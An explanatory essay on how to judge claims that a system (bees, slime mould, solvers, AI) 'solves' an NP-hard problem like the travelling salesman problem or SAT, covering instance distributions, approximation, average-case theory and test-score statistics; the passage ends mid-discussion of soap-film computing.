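# Evaluating Claims That a System Solves a Hard Problem: General Competence or Easy Instances

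## Problems, instances and what it means to solve one

Reports that a system "solves a hard problem" appear in biology, computer science and artificial intelligence. The system may be a bumblebee flying between flowers, a person drawing a route on a screen, a program searching for a way to satisfy a logical formula, or a language model answering questions. Researchers nearly always support the claim by choosing some cases, running the system on them and measuring how well it does. What the measurement supports depends heavily on the cases. If they share a feature that makes a simple rule sufficient, a system that follows the rule will score as well as one with a general method, and nobody can tell from the score which kind of system it is. Computer scientists have terms for describing this difference.

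### Two problems

A problem here is a general question with blanks to fill, and an instance is that question with the blanks filled in. For example, "What is 7 times 8?" is an instance of multiplication.

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) asks for the shortest closed tour that visits every given place once. An instance specifies the places and the distances between them. For four places at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, there are three different tours. The tour around the edge of the square has length 4, and the two that cross both diagonals have length about 4.83, so the tour around the edge is the solution.

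Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that every clause holds. A clause is a list of alternatives, such as "A or not B", and it holds if at least one of them does. For example, setting B to true satisfies both "A or B" and "not A or B". Adding a third clause, "not B", leaves the formula with no solution, because B must then be false, and the first clause requires A to be true while the second requires A to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that real instances arise when engineers check whether a set of specifications is consistent, for example for a conference timetable or a circuit board.

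Brute force solves both problems while the instances are tiny. A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and *n* places allow (*n* − 1)!/2 tours, which for 22 places is about 2.5 × 10¹⁹. In the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, William Cook and colleagues dispute a Washington Post claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That figure is roughly right if the laptop tries every tour, at a billion tours a second. But a method that Richard Bellman published in 1962 guarantees the best tour in about 2ⁿ*n*² steps. For 22 cities that is about two billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

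### What NP-hard means

Even Bellman's method becomes hopeless at 100 cities, and "hard" refers to this kind of difficulty. Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the instance's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment can be checked clause by clause. So is the TSP in the form "is there a tour no longer than this budget?" A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. SAT and the TSP are both NP-hard, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method for either or proved that there is none. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow advised readers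 of Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect AI to settle it soon.

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst instances, so ordinary instances can still be easy. Kun (2017), in *NP-hard does not mean hard*, illustrates this with the video game Super Mario, which is NP-hard in a generalised form. The proof converts any logical formula into a level that a player can finish exactly when the formula has a solution, so a program able to finish every possible level could also decide SAT. These levels are too contorted for any designer to ship. Ordinary levels encode no formulas, and fairly simple programs can finish them.

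Hardness is therefore a property of a problem, not of any single instance. The four corners of the square are an instance of an NP-hard problem, and a child can solve that instance. For any finite list of instances, there is a program that just prints the stored answers. Reporting that an animal or a machine "solved an NP-hard problem" because it found the answer to some instances leaves out what a reader most needs to know, which is what those instances were like.

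### One rule on two layouts

A heuristic is a rule that often gives good answers but is not guaranteed to find the best answer, or to run quickly, on every instance. For the TSP, the most natural heuristic is nearest neighbour, which always goes to the closest unvisited place and returns home when none remain.

A nest and five flowers sit at the corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1. A bee that always flies to the nearest unvisited flower can start with either of the two flowers adjacent to the nest, since they are equally close. After that, the next flower around the ring is always 1 away and any other unvisited flower is at least 1.73 away, so the bee follows the ring and returns to the nest after flying a distance of 6. No tour is shorter, because every tour has six legs and no two points are less than 1 apart.

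In another case, the nest is at 0 on a straight line, with flowers at 1, −1.5 and 4. The bee first visits the closest flower, at 1. From there the flower at −1.5 is 2.5 away and the flower at 4 is 3 away, so the bee turns back past its nest to −1.5. It then flies 5.5 to reach 4, and 4 more to get home, for a total of 1 + 2.5 + 5.5 + 4 = 13. A bee that flew out to 4, back to −1.5 and home, visiting the flower at 1 on the way, would fly only 11.

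Researchers usually express a shortfall like this as an optimality gap, the percentage by which a solution's objective value (here, tour length) exceeds the best known value. The extra distance is 2 and the best tour is 11, so the gap is 18.2%. Formulas vary, so a gap is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. Some researchers divide by the value of the solution they found, which here gives 2/13, or 15.4%. Others measure from a proven lower bound because they don't know the best possible value.

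The bee did the same thing on both layouts. Someone who had seen only the hexagon would have good reason to think it could find shortest routes, while someone who had seen only the line would think it was bad at finding them.

### Good answers, best answers and proofs

A short argument about all possible tours showed that the hexagon tour was optimal. A similar argument works for the line. Any closed tour must cover the stretch between −1.5 and 4 at least twice, once in each direction, so no tour can be shorter than 11. Proving that a tour is optimal is separate work from finding it, so "solve" has at least three meanings in ordinary use. It can mean finding a good answer, finding the best answer, or proving that an answer is the best (or, in SAT, that no answer exists).

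On large instances, the three can be months apart. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that in December 2024 Cook sent a table of walking times between 81,998 Korean bars to Keld Helsgaun, who writes the leading heuristic program for the TSP. Helsgaun had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds an hour after receiving the file, and one of 15,386,177 seconds the next day. The second tour was 0.09% shorter, a difference of a little under four hours on a walk of 178 days. It was the best possible tour, but nobody knew that yet.

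The proof took about two more months, and the whole computation used roughly 44 years of processor time, spread over many machines. The team relaxed the problem so that a tour could use a fraction of a road. The shortest fractional solution can't be longer than the shortest real tour, so its length is a lower bound. They then added restrictions that every real tour satisfies, and split the remaining possibilities into cases, until the lower bound equaled the length of Helsgaun's tour.

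It is harder to guarantee that a tour is the shortest than to find a good one. *In Pursuit of the Traveling Salesman* (Cook, 2017) describes a contest over a 33-city tour. Apparently no one in the country could produce a route guaranteed to be the shortest, although a team had done so for a larger American tour in 1954.

SAT leaves less room for partial success, because an assignment that satisfies all but one clause doesn't settle whether the formula is satisfiable. A satisfying assignment proves that it is, but proving that none exists requires an argument that covers every assignment. A system that is good at finding satisfying assignments may be unable to supply such an argument, and a test made up only of satisfiable formulas would not reveal this.

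### How far a claim reaches

A claim of success also has a scope. The narrowest claim covers only the instances tested. A wider one covers an instance distribution, which is the rule or source that determines which instances appear and how often. Examples are flowers scattered at random over a square field, or the rounds that one courier company drives in a year. The widest claim covers every instance of the problem, and this is what "solves" means by definition in computer science. *Algorithms*, a set of course notes from Washington State University, states that an algorithm solves a problem only if it halts with the correct output for every instance.

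The verdict on nearest neighbour depends on the scope. On the hexagon it is optimal. For a distribution, *Random Shortest Paths* (2013) proves a result about maps in which the links between places have random lengths and the distance between two places is the length of the shortest path between them. On such maps, the expected ratio of the length of the rule's tour to that of the best tour stays below a fixed constant, however many places there are.

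No such constant holds over all instances. Hougardy and Wilde (2014), in *On the Nearest Neighbor Rule for the Metric Traveling Salesman Problem*, place the cities on a grid two rows high. The best tour goes out along one row and back along the other. The nearest-neighbour rule leaves many ties open on a grid, and one way of breaking them repeatedly leaves cities behind, so the traveller must make long trips back for them. Shifting the cities very slightly removes the ties and makes this bad tour the only one the rule allows. With 1,018 cities, the bad tour is more than twice as long as the best one. With about a million, it is at least 4.75 times as long, and the ratio keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of cities.

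A report can move from the narrowest scope to the widest without anyone writing a sentence that feels false. Suppose a laboratory tests bees on regular rings of flowers and observes that "the bees took the shortest route around each ring". In the abstract, this becomes "bees find the shortest route between flowers", which omits the rings and seems to cover flowers in general, or at least some distribution of them that nobody has described. The press office then learns that finding the shortest route between places is called the travelling salesman problem, and announces that bees have solved it. Testing more regular rings would not have prevented this, because the nearest unvisited flower is always the next one round, so the simple rule of always going to the nearest unvisited flower would give the shortest route every time.

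Real headlines about bumblebees have gone further and claimed that computers cannot solve the problem. The Aperiodical's *Apiological* objects that this confuses several meanings of "solve". Computers have no known method that is fast on every instance, but the bees found a short route on only a few small layouts, which a computer could do almost instantly.

None of this counts against simple rules. A courier whose customers all live along one road should drive to one end, then to the other, and go home. This rule is optimal on every line, including the one where nearest neighbour failed. Practical solvers all exploit some kind of structure. According to *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017), the leading type of SAT program, which learns a new clause from each contradiction it runs into, routinely handles real-world formulas with millions of variables.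 The usual explanation is that industrial formulas have a structure that the programs somehow use. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) notes that solvers specialise in either industrial or random formulas, and that the SAT competitions put the two in separate tracks. The separate tracks make the scope of each solver public, and an engineer with a circuit to check loses nothing by that limit. The fault in the story about the bees was the scope that the report claimed, and it would have been the same fault if the bees had used a much cleverer method than nearest neighbour.

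Success on structured instances leads some people to say that NP-hard problems are "basically solved" in practice. Kun, whose essay on Super Mario had encouraged some readers to think so, answered them in Halfspace's *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023). At Google he had worked on optimisation models for planning data centres, which soon became too large for the best commercial solvers to handle in about twelve hours. Those solvers stop once the gap between their best solution and a proven lower bound falls below a threshold set by the user. He found that solving time grew exponentially when closing the last 0.01% of the gap, and with badly chosen units that small percentage can contain most of the decisions that matter. His team had to split the model into pieces and give up the overall optimum so that the solver could finish.

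## What complexity theory and statistics permit one to conclude

Kun's planning models became unmanageable as they grew, and NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows with size. For each size *n*, computer scientists take a method's slowest run over all instances of that size and ask how this worst-case time increases with *n*. If P ≠ NP, then for any polynomial in *n*, the running time of every correct method for an NP-hard problem exceeds that polynomial on arbitrarily large instances. This implies nothing about any particular size. A bee that finds the best tour of six flowers therefore doesn't contradict the theory, and the theory gives no reason to find the bee's success impressive.

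### Growth and practice

A result from October 2026 shows how poorly the growth rate of an algorithm's running time can predict its speed in practice. The exponential time hypothesis held that, for some constant *c* > 0, every method for 3-SAT (SAT with three variables or negated variables in each clause) needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps on the worst formulas with *n* variables. OpenAI refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2 to the power *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*), ignoring constant factors in the exponent. That exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. An internal Claude model had found such an algorithm with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

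Using the settings in OpenAI's paper, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Lance Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never beat the clause-learning programs engineers already use. The algorithm also does not help with the TSP, because translating a tour problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

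In late November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The result concerns computations built only from addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that these may be much weaker than ordinary programs, so P versus NP remains open. Fortnow doubts that an answer is near, but Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote the theorist Scott Aaronson's feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". This disagreement matters little for judging a bee or a solver because, as Computational Complexity points out, P could equal NP through a method too slow ever to use, and P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that work well on the instances people care about.

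### Easy on average, over which instances?

Anyone who says that typical instances are easy has to define "typical". Leonid Levin proposed a theory for this in 1984. Ben-David, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *On the Theory of Average Case Complexity*, set out its basic object, a distributional problem, which is a pair consisting of a problem and a probability distribution over its instances. Levin counts a method as fast on average if, for some constant ε > 0,

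Σ μ(*x*) · *t*(*x*)^ε / |*x*| is finite,

where the sum runs over all instances *x*, μ(*x*) is the probability of *x*, *t*(*x*) is the running time and |*x*| is the instance's length.

The exponent ε in Levin's definition fixes a fault in the simpler definition, which requires only that the expected running time be polynomial. Suppose a method takes *n* steps on nearly every instance of size *n*, but 2ⁿ steps on one instance in 2ⁿ. Its expected time is about *n* + 1. On a machine that squares every running time, the rare instance takes 4ⁿ steps and adds 2ⁿ to the average, so the expected time becomes exponential. Squaring should not affect whether a method counts as polynomial on average, since the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Levin's definition meets this requirement because halving ε cancels the squaring.

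*Average Case Completeness* (Gurevich, 1991) describes another reasonable meaning of "fast on average", which requires only that slow instances become rare as size increases. A method can meet this definition and still be slow in Levin's sense if its rare slow runs take long enough.

Whether a problem is easy on average can depend entirely on the distribution of instances. The NP-hard Hamiltonian circuit problem is to decide whether a closed route along existing roads visits every town exactly once. Gurevich cites an algorithm that solves it in polynomial expected time on maps in which each possible road exists with the same fixed probability. Large maps of this kind have so many roads that a circuit almost always exists. But if a distribution puts all its weight, at each size, on the instance that takes a given method longest, the method's average time equals its worst-case time. Random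 3-SAT also has easy and hard regions, depending on the number of clauses per variable.

Ordinary hardness proofs do not show which distributions of instances are hard. Such a proof converts instances of a known hard problem into instances of a new one, and the resulting instances may be as unusual as the Super Mario levels that encode formulas. Levin's theory therefore forbids conversions that turn likely instances into very rare ones. Gurevich notes that this restriction makes the proofs much harder, and he wondered why there were so few. According to Ben-David and colleagues, P ≠ NP is not known to imply that any problem in NP is hard on average under a simple distribution, although they gave strong evidence that some are. So one cannot infer how difficult a benchmark's instances are from the fact that its problem is NP-hard.

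Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001, lies between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary chooses an instance, and a little random noise is then added to its numbers. The smoothed running time at size *n* is the largest expected running time the adversary can force with an instance of that size. With no noise this is the worst-case time, and with overwhelming noise it is an average over random instances. Spielman and Teng used the idea to explain why the simplex method, a standard way of optimising under linear constraints, is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on some specially built inputs. They proved that its smoothed running time is polynomial in the size of the input and in 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise.

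A similar result holds for 2-opt, a TSP heuristic that keeps replacing two legs of a tour with a shorter pair until no such swap helps. On some layouts in the plane it can take exponentially many swaps, but Matthias Englert, Heiko Röglin and Berthold Vöcking proved that the expected number is polynomial if the cities are first moved slightly at random, so a hard layout is unlikely to stay hard after such a change. Whether this applies to real instances depends on whether they contain such noise. Measured locations plausibly do, but a formula describing a circuit does not, since changing one of its variables at random would make it describe a different circuit. The result also covers only how soon 2-opt stops, not how good the final tour is.

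### Nearly the best tour

Most reports about routing describe good tours, not proven optimal ones. A modest guarantee is easy to obtain. If detours are never shorter than direct trips, a program can quickly find a tour at most twice as long as the best one, on every instance. Removing one leg from the best tour leaves a set of links that connects every city, so the shortest connecting network is no longer than the best tour. A program can find this network quickly. Walking all the way round it uses each link twice, so the walk is at most twice as long as the best tour, and skipping cities already visited never lengthens it.

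Computers can do far better on the Euclidean TSP, where the cities lie on a flat map and distances are measured in straight lines. Finding the best tour is still NP-hard, but Arora's *Approximation schemes for NP-hard geometric optimization problems* gives algorithms that get within any fixed percentage of the best tour in polynomial time. The method encloses the cities in a large square, shifts it at random, and keeps cutting it into quarters until every piece holds at most one city. A tour may cross the dividing lines only at evenly spaced points called portals, and forcing the best tour through them lengthens it slightly. The longest dividing lines have the most widely spaced portals and so cause the longest detours, but the random shift makes it unlikely that one of them cuts any particular leg. With enough portals, the total increase stays within the chosen percentage at least half the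 time, and trying every shift guarantees finding one that works.

The algorithm then works up from the smallest squares. For each square, it records in a table the set of paths with the smallest total length for every way of entering and leaving through the portals. It then combines the tables of four squares into the table for the next larger square. This saves time because the algorithm never has to consider all the cities at once.

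Mömke and Zhou (2024), in *A Linear Time Gap-ETH-Tight Approximation Scheme for Euclidean TSP*, reduced the running time in the plane to *n* · 2^(*c*/ε), where *c* is a constant and ε is the fraction by which a tour may exceed the shortest one. For a fixed ε, doubling the number of cities doubles the running time. Reducing the permitted excess from 5% to 1% makes the exponent five times as large. Arora says that his own version can't compete with practical TSP heuristics.

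Still, these guarantees change what a near-optimal tour is evidence for. If an animal or a neural network stays within 5% of the best tour on flat maps, it has done something that a polynomial-time method can do on every flat map. Closing the remaining gap is the NP-hard part of the problem. The route may be excellent for a delivery company, and finding it may be impressive for a bee, but the problem's NP-hardness is no reason to rate either achievement more highly.

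How hard the TSP is depends on the type of distance. Arora reports that when the only requirement is that a detour is never shorter than the direct trip, as with walking times over a network of paths, it is NP-hard to guarantee a tour within some fixed percentage of the shortest. Flat maps are easier even for exact methods. Mömke and Zhou cite an exact method for flat maps that takes time exponential in √*n*, whereas the general problem takes time exponential in *n*. A routing result on random points in a square therefore comes from an unusually easy version of the TSP.

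### The average over every possible function

One well-known theorem might seem to rule out general competence altogether. David Wolpert and William Macready published it in 1997 as the no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation. They take a finite set *X* of candidate solutions and a finite set *Y* of possible scores. A function *f* gives every candidate a score. A search method examines candidates one at a time, never repeating one, and chooses the next on the basis of the scores it has seen. Let P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *a*) be the probability that method *a* has seen the sequence of scores *s* after examining *m* candidates. For any two methods *a* and *b*, and any *s* and *m*,

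Σ P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over every function from *X* to *Y*, each with equal weight. It follows that all methods have the same average performance, on any measure that depends only on the scores seen.

As a small example, three closed boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, and a searcher may open two of them to look for a 1. Whichever two the searcher opens, at least one holds a 1 in six of the eight possible arrangements. Seeing the first box does not help in choosing the second, because each remaining box is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 whatever the first one held.

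That independence comes entirely from averaging uniformly over all functions from *X* to *Y*, nearly all of which are patternless lists, unlike the problems people care about. On a map, for example, tours that share most of their legs tend to have similar lengths, which is why heuristics like 2-opt work. A TSP program can also use the map itself, while the search methods in Wolpert and Macready's theorem use only the scores of candidates they have tried. Their theorem counts candidates examined, so it doesn't rule out a method that is correct on every instance, such as brute force for the TSP, which is slow. It does show that no search method is better than another without assumptions about the functions being searched, so anyone who reports that one method beats another should say on which functions.

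### What a score is made of

The same dependence appears in any test score. Divide the instances into classes, and let *D*(*c*) be the share of class *c* in the test distribution and *a*(*c*) the system's accuracy on that class. Then

expected accuracy = Σ *D*(*c*) · *a*(*c*), summed over all classes.

Suppose a simple rule is always right on regular instances and always wrong on irregular ones. It scores 99% on a test where 99% of the instances are regular, and the same rule scores 5% on a test where only 5% are. On yes-or-no questions, a rule that guesses on irregular instances scores higher than one that is always wrong, which makes the weakness harder to see.

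| System | Expected score, 99% regular | Expected score, 5% regular |
|---|---|---|
| Right on regular instances, wrong on the rest | 99% | 5% |
| Right on regular instances, guesses yes or no on the rest | 99.5% | 52.5% |
| Right on 90% of each class | 90% | 90% |

The steadier system does worse in the first comparison and much better in the second, so even the ranking of two systems depends on the distribution of instances.

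A reader who knows only the expected accuracy on the whole test can still calculate a minimum accuracy for a class of instances. If the expected accuracy is *s* and the class makes up a share *w* of the test, accuracy on the class is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)/*w*, because at worst every error falls inside it. If *s* is 99%, accuracy must be at least 90% on a class that makes up a tenth of the test, but it could be zero on a class that makes up a hundredth. Publishing the accuracy for each class makes this calculation unnecessary, but only for classes that the researchers thought to separate.

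### When a system never fails in testing

A perfect score cannot show that the failure rate is zero, however many trials it covers, but it can put an upper bound on that rate. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of a distribution, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials with no failures, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. After 20 such trials, the rule gives a bound of 15%, and the exact bound is 13.9%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

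The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the trials. Under the first weighting in the table, 99% of instances are regular and the simple rule fails on the other 1%. A test of 300 instances drawn this way has a 4.9% chance of including no irregular ones, in which case the rule scores 100%. Under the second weighting, the same rule fails 95% of the time. A longer test under the first weighting would only measure the 1% more precisely. Similarly, a test without failures on 50-city maps puts no bound on the failure rate at 500 cities.

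Test cases can also easily fail to be independent. Suppose a researcher writes ten templates and produces 30 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. If success depends only on the template, the 300 cases amount to ten independent trials, and a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. If the researcher chooses the test cases after seeing which ones the system passes, the guarantee no longer holds at all.

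### Whether a complexity class says anything about intelligence

Planning a sequence of actions and finding the best explanation of some evidence are both NP-hard in their general forms. Some people conclude that this limits what any intelligent system can do, because the hardness results hold however intelligent the system is. For practical evidence, they can point to the package managers Kun describes in Halfspace. These programs choose compatible versions of software, and their developers had to write their own solvers with specialised rules because the standard ones were too slow. Researchers scheduling ranger patrols against poachers also found that the best general solvers could not handle problems of the size they needed. On this view, the complexity class is a decent guide to how much computation a task will take, even though exceptions are common.

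Critics reply that an intelligent system rarely needs to do what the theorem rules out. It can accept a travelling-salesman tour slightly longer than the shortest one, or a method that occasionally fails, and it can use more hardware. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Protein folding is NP-hard in simplified models, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. Those proteins evolved, so they come from a very particular distribution of instances. Fortnow goes further in Computational Complexity and asks what a fast method for NP problems would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means.

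The two sides disagreed over a proof that Iris van Rooij and colleagues published in 2024. They defined a learning problem in which a machine receives samples of human behaviour in various situations and must find a program of limited length that behaves in a human-like way noticeably more often than chance. They proved this problem intractable under standard assumptions, and concluded that nobody could build human-like AI this way in practice. Michael Guerzhoy objected that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviour. Real human behaviour has structure, and a particular learning system has built-in tendencies that may or may not suit it. The objection seems right, and the same one applies to the bee. A theorem about arbitrary instances doesn't settle what happens on instances from a particular source, so deciding whether learning from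 human data succeeds takes other evidence.

A problem's complexity class constrains the broadest claims about a system. If a system finds the exact answer to every TSP instance in polynomial time, then P = NP, so anyone who claims this should expect to be asked for a proof. For narrower claims, the class is a poor measure of how hard a problem will be for a given system. Adding a long list of numbers takes a single pass, which puts it among the easiest problems in P, but in 2022 Fortnow named it as something that machine learning seemed unable to learn.

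## Animals, people and physical systems on routing and causal tasks

Foraging bumblebees settle into a trapline, a regular circuit between places where food replenishes. *Travel Optimization by Foraging Bumblebees* (Lihoreau, Chittka and Raine, 2010) reports the careful experiment behind the bee headlines. The experiment tested an old idea that a bee visits flowers in the order in which it first found them, and was not designed to compare bees with computers.

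The researchers put four artificial flowers in a flight room 8.7 metres long. Each flower held a quarter of the sugar solution that a bee could carry, so the bee had to visit all four to fill up. The flowers started together, and the researchers moved them apart in stages to control the order in which a bee met the four locations. They chose an order that gave a route of 33.45 metres per trip, compared with 22.2 metres for the shortest route. Each of 11 bees made 20 trips at every stage.

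A bee can visit four flowers in 24 orders, and two of them (the same loop flown in opposite directions) are the shortest. In the final layout, the average bee tried about seven orders. The bees visited the flowers in the order they had discovered them on only 3% of trips and flew a shortest route on 38%, compared with 8% expected by chance. About four-fifths of the bees used a shortest route more than any other. Ten of the bees came back the next day and flew a shortest route on 40% of trips. So discovery order does not fix a bee's route, and bees can find a shorter one with practice. Lihoreau and colleagues called the task "analogous to" the traveling salesman problem and thought that trial and error could explain the result.

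### The press release and its critics

Queen Mary, University of London announced that bumblebees can solve a problem that "keeps computers busy for days". It said that the bees were "effectively solving" the TSP and that computers solve it by comparing all possible routes. Chittka added that bees in nature link hundreds of flowers. But the bees in the experiment linked only four, so the university was applying a fact about large instances to a tiny one. Computers also don't compare all routes on large instances, as Bellman's method and the Korean bar tour show.

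The Mary Sue's *Enough Already* objected to the coverage, which included the Guardian headline "Bees' tiny brains beat computers, study finds". Even if a bee flew a route between a million flowers, it argued, someone would need a computer to check whether the route was the shortest, and nobody would know how the bee would do with a million and one. This is correct if "solve" means solving problems of every size, though no finite test of a computer program could establish that either. The university's next announcement, *How bumblebees tackle the traveling salesman problem* (2011), was more careful. In it, Nigel Raine said that bees solve "simple versions" of the problem, but he repeated the mistake about how computers work. Meadows (2012) made the same mistake in *Understanding the Flight of the Bumblebee*, a journal's summary of the next experiment.

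### Five flowers in a field

That experiment took place outdoors. In *Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers*, Lihoreau, Raine and colleagues (2012) set five flowers at the corners of a regular pentagon with 50-metre sides, too far apart for a bee to see one from another. A bee can visit five flowers in 120 different orders. One untrained bee, tracked by radar, flew 1,953 metres on its first trip. Near the end of training, five experienced bees averaged 458 metres, where the shortest route was 312 metres. All seven bees in the study settled on one of the two best orders, which they first used after about 18 trips.

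On a pentagon, though, the nearest-neighbour rule also gives the shortest route, so we can't tell from the final routes whether the bees did anything cleverer. The evidence against the rule comes from their mistakes, because on 52% of the trips to all five flowers, a bee flew at least once to a flower that was not a neighbour of the one it was leaving.

The researchers then removed one flower, put a new one elsewhere, and followed three of the bees for eight more trips. The bees kept visiting the empty spot at the usual point in their sequence. One found the new flower on its first trip and had worked it into a new shortest route by the third. The other two never found it.

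### Layouts where the nearest flower misleads

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer for the distribution of instances in a test but not for the problem as a whole. A transfer test uses cases where a suspected shortcut fails and a general method would still work. Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues (2011) effectively ran one in *Bees do not use nearest-neighbour rules for optimization of multi-location routes*. They placed six flowers so that the nearest-neighbour route was 33.8 metres long and the shortest route was 24.6 metres. Eight bees made 80 trips each.

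There are 720 orders in which to visit six flowers, and the average bee used about 11 of them. Six of the eight bees flew a shortest route more often than any other, and the other two flew one second most often. The bees flew the nearest-neighbour route on only 0.3% of trips. These results are strong evidence against the nearest-neighbour rule but weaker evidence that the bees were good at the TSP, because they flew a shortest route on only 21% of trips. Over the last ten trips, their average distance, including returns to flowers they had already emptied, was still 56% above the minimum.

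The shortest route also ran in a ring around the six flowers, so a bee that kept turning the same way could find it without comparing many alternatives. Seven of the eight bees consistently preferred to fly either clockwise or anticlockwise, and Lihoreau and colleagues suggested something similar.

Ten-flower layouts are harder for bees. *A Simple Iterative Model Accurately Captures Complex Trapline Formation by Bumblebees* (Reynolds, Lihoreau and Chittka, 2013) reviews an earlier study by Kazuharu Ohashi and colleagues that used three such layouts. Three of six bees settled on a shortest route in the layout where the nearest flower usually lay straight ahead, compared with none of five where reaching the nearest flower meant turning and one of five in a third, triangular layout. According to The Aperiodical, one change to the layout moved two rows of flowers closer together, after which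 the nearest-neighbour route was no longer the shortest and the bees flew a variety of longer routes. The results are in the direction expected if bees depend on local cues, but the samples are very small. If the layout made no difference, all three successes among the 11 bees in the first two layouts would still fall in the easier one about one time in eight.

### A bee that remembers its best route

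The 2012 field study also offered a model of how a bee could improve its route without planning or a map, and Reynolds and colleagues developed it. The model bee starts with a probability for each hop between two places, with shorter hops more likely. Whenever it visits all the flowers by a route no longer than its shortest so far, the model multiplies the probability of every hop in that route by a fixed factor, then rescales the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. This makes the bee more likely to repeat that route. For example, if a hop has probability 0.6 and the factor is 2, its probability rises to 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4), or 0.75.

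For the three ten-flower layouts, the model predicts that 80%, 10% and 0% of bees will settle on a shortest route within 65 trips. The real results rank the layouts in the same order. With 20 flowers scattered at random, swapping two flowers in the sequence would shorten about 98.5% of the best routes that model bees found in a day. Reynolds and colleagues conclude that the method becomes impractical at 20 or more locations. They suggest that real bees, which visit hundreds of flowers, may use it to link patches of flowers rather than single flowers.

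The model fits the data less closely than this suggests. The researchers counted it as agreeing with the data when a statistical test failed to reject it, but with only seven or eight bees, such a test can easily miss a poor fit. They also needed a factor of about 2 for the field but about 1.1 for the flight rooms. When The Aperiodical's author re-ran the model on the six-flower layout, the simulated bee took the nearest-neighbour route more often than a real bee had, and it stopped experimenting sooner. *Bumblebees learn foraging routes through exploitation–exploration cycles* (Kembro, Lihoreau and colleagues, 2019) emphasises that real bees continue experimenting. The model probably isn't exactly what bees do, but it does show that a very simple mechanism can produce results like those of 2010 and 2012.

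### Slime mould and soap films

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell that spreads towards food in a network of tubes. Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues reported in *Intelligence* (2000) that it could find the shortest path between two points in a maze. According to their method, as quoted by Science Buddies, they let the mould fill the maze, then placed food at both ends, which were connected by four possible routes. The result is real, but finding the shortest path between two points is easy for computers, unlike the TSP, and a random choice among the four routes would be right a quarter of the time.

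Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2018) tested the mould on the TSP itself in *Remarkable problem-solving ability of unicellular amoeboid organism and its mechanism*. They grew it on a chip with 64 lanes, one for each combination of eight cities and eight positions in the tour. A branch in lane C1, for example, meant that city C came first. The mould grows into lanes to reach nutrients and withdraws from light. Every six seconds, a computer measured the branches and chose which lanes to light, using a formula that penalised repeated cities, two cities in one position, and long distances between consecutive cities. Only the computer stored the distances between cities, so any solution came from the mould and the computer together.

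The team tested one map at each size from four to eight cities, with tour lengths scaled so that the shortest was 100 and the longest 200. The mould's tours averaged between 129 and 142 on each map, only 6% to 14% below the average of all possible tours. The mould found the shortest tour on the four-city and six-city maps but never on the other three.

The four-city map has only three tours, and the published averages imply that their lengths were 100, 160 and 200. They also imply that the mould settled on the shortest tour in five of its ten successful runs and the longest in three. Random choice would produce the shortest tour in at least five of ten runs about 20% of the time, so this result is no evidence of skill. The eight-city result is better evidence. Over 21 successful runs, the mould's tours had an average length of 133.8, against 149.1 for all tours, and this advantage almost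 vanished when the team added noise to the computer's measurements.

Zhu and colleagues emphasised that the time to reach a tour grew only linearly, from 22 minutes at four cities to 46 at eight. But this is the time to reach any valid tour, even one with a long route. A computer can produce a valid tour in linear time by listing the cities in alphabetical order.

The Steiner tree problem, which is NP-hard, asks for the shortest network connecting a set of points, with extra junctions allowed. Dipping two glass plates joined by pins into soapy water forms a film that connects the pins, and surface tension shortens it. In 2004 Bringsjord and Taylor argued in *P=NP* that the film forms the shortest network, that dipping takes hardly any steps, and that a computer could simulate the physics efficiently, so P equals NP.

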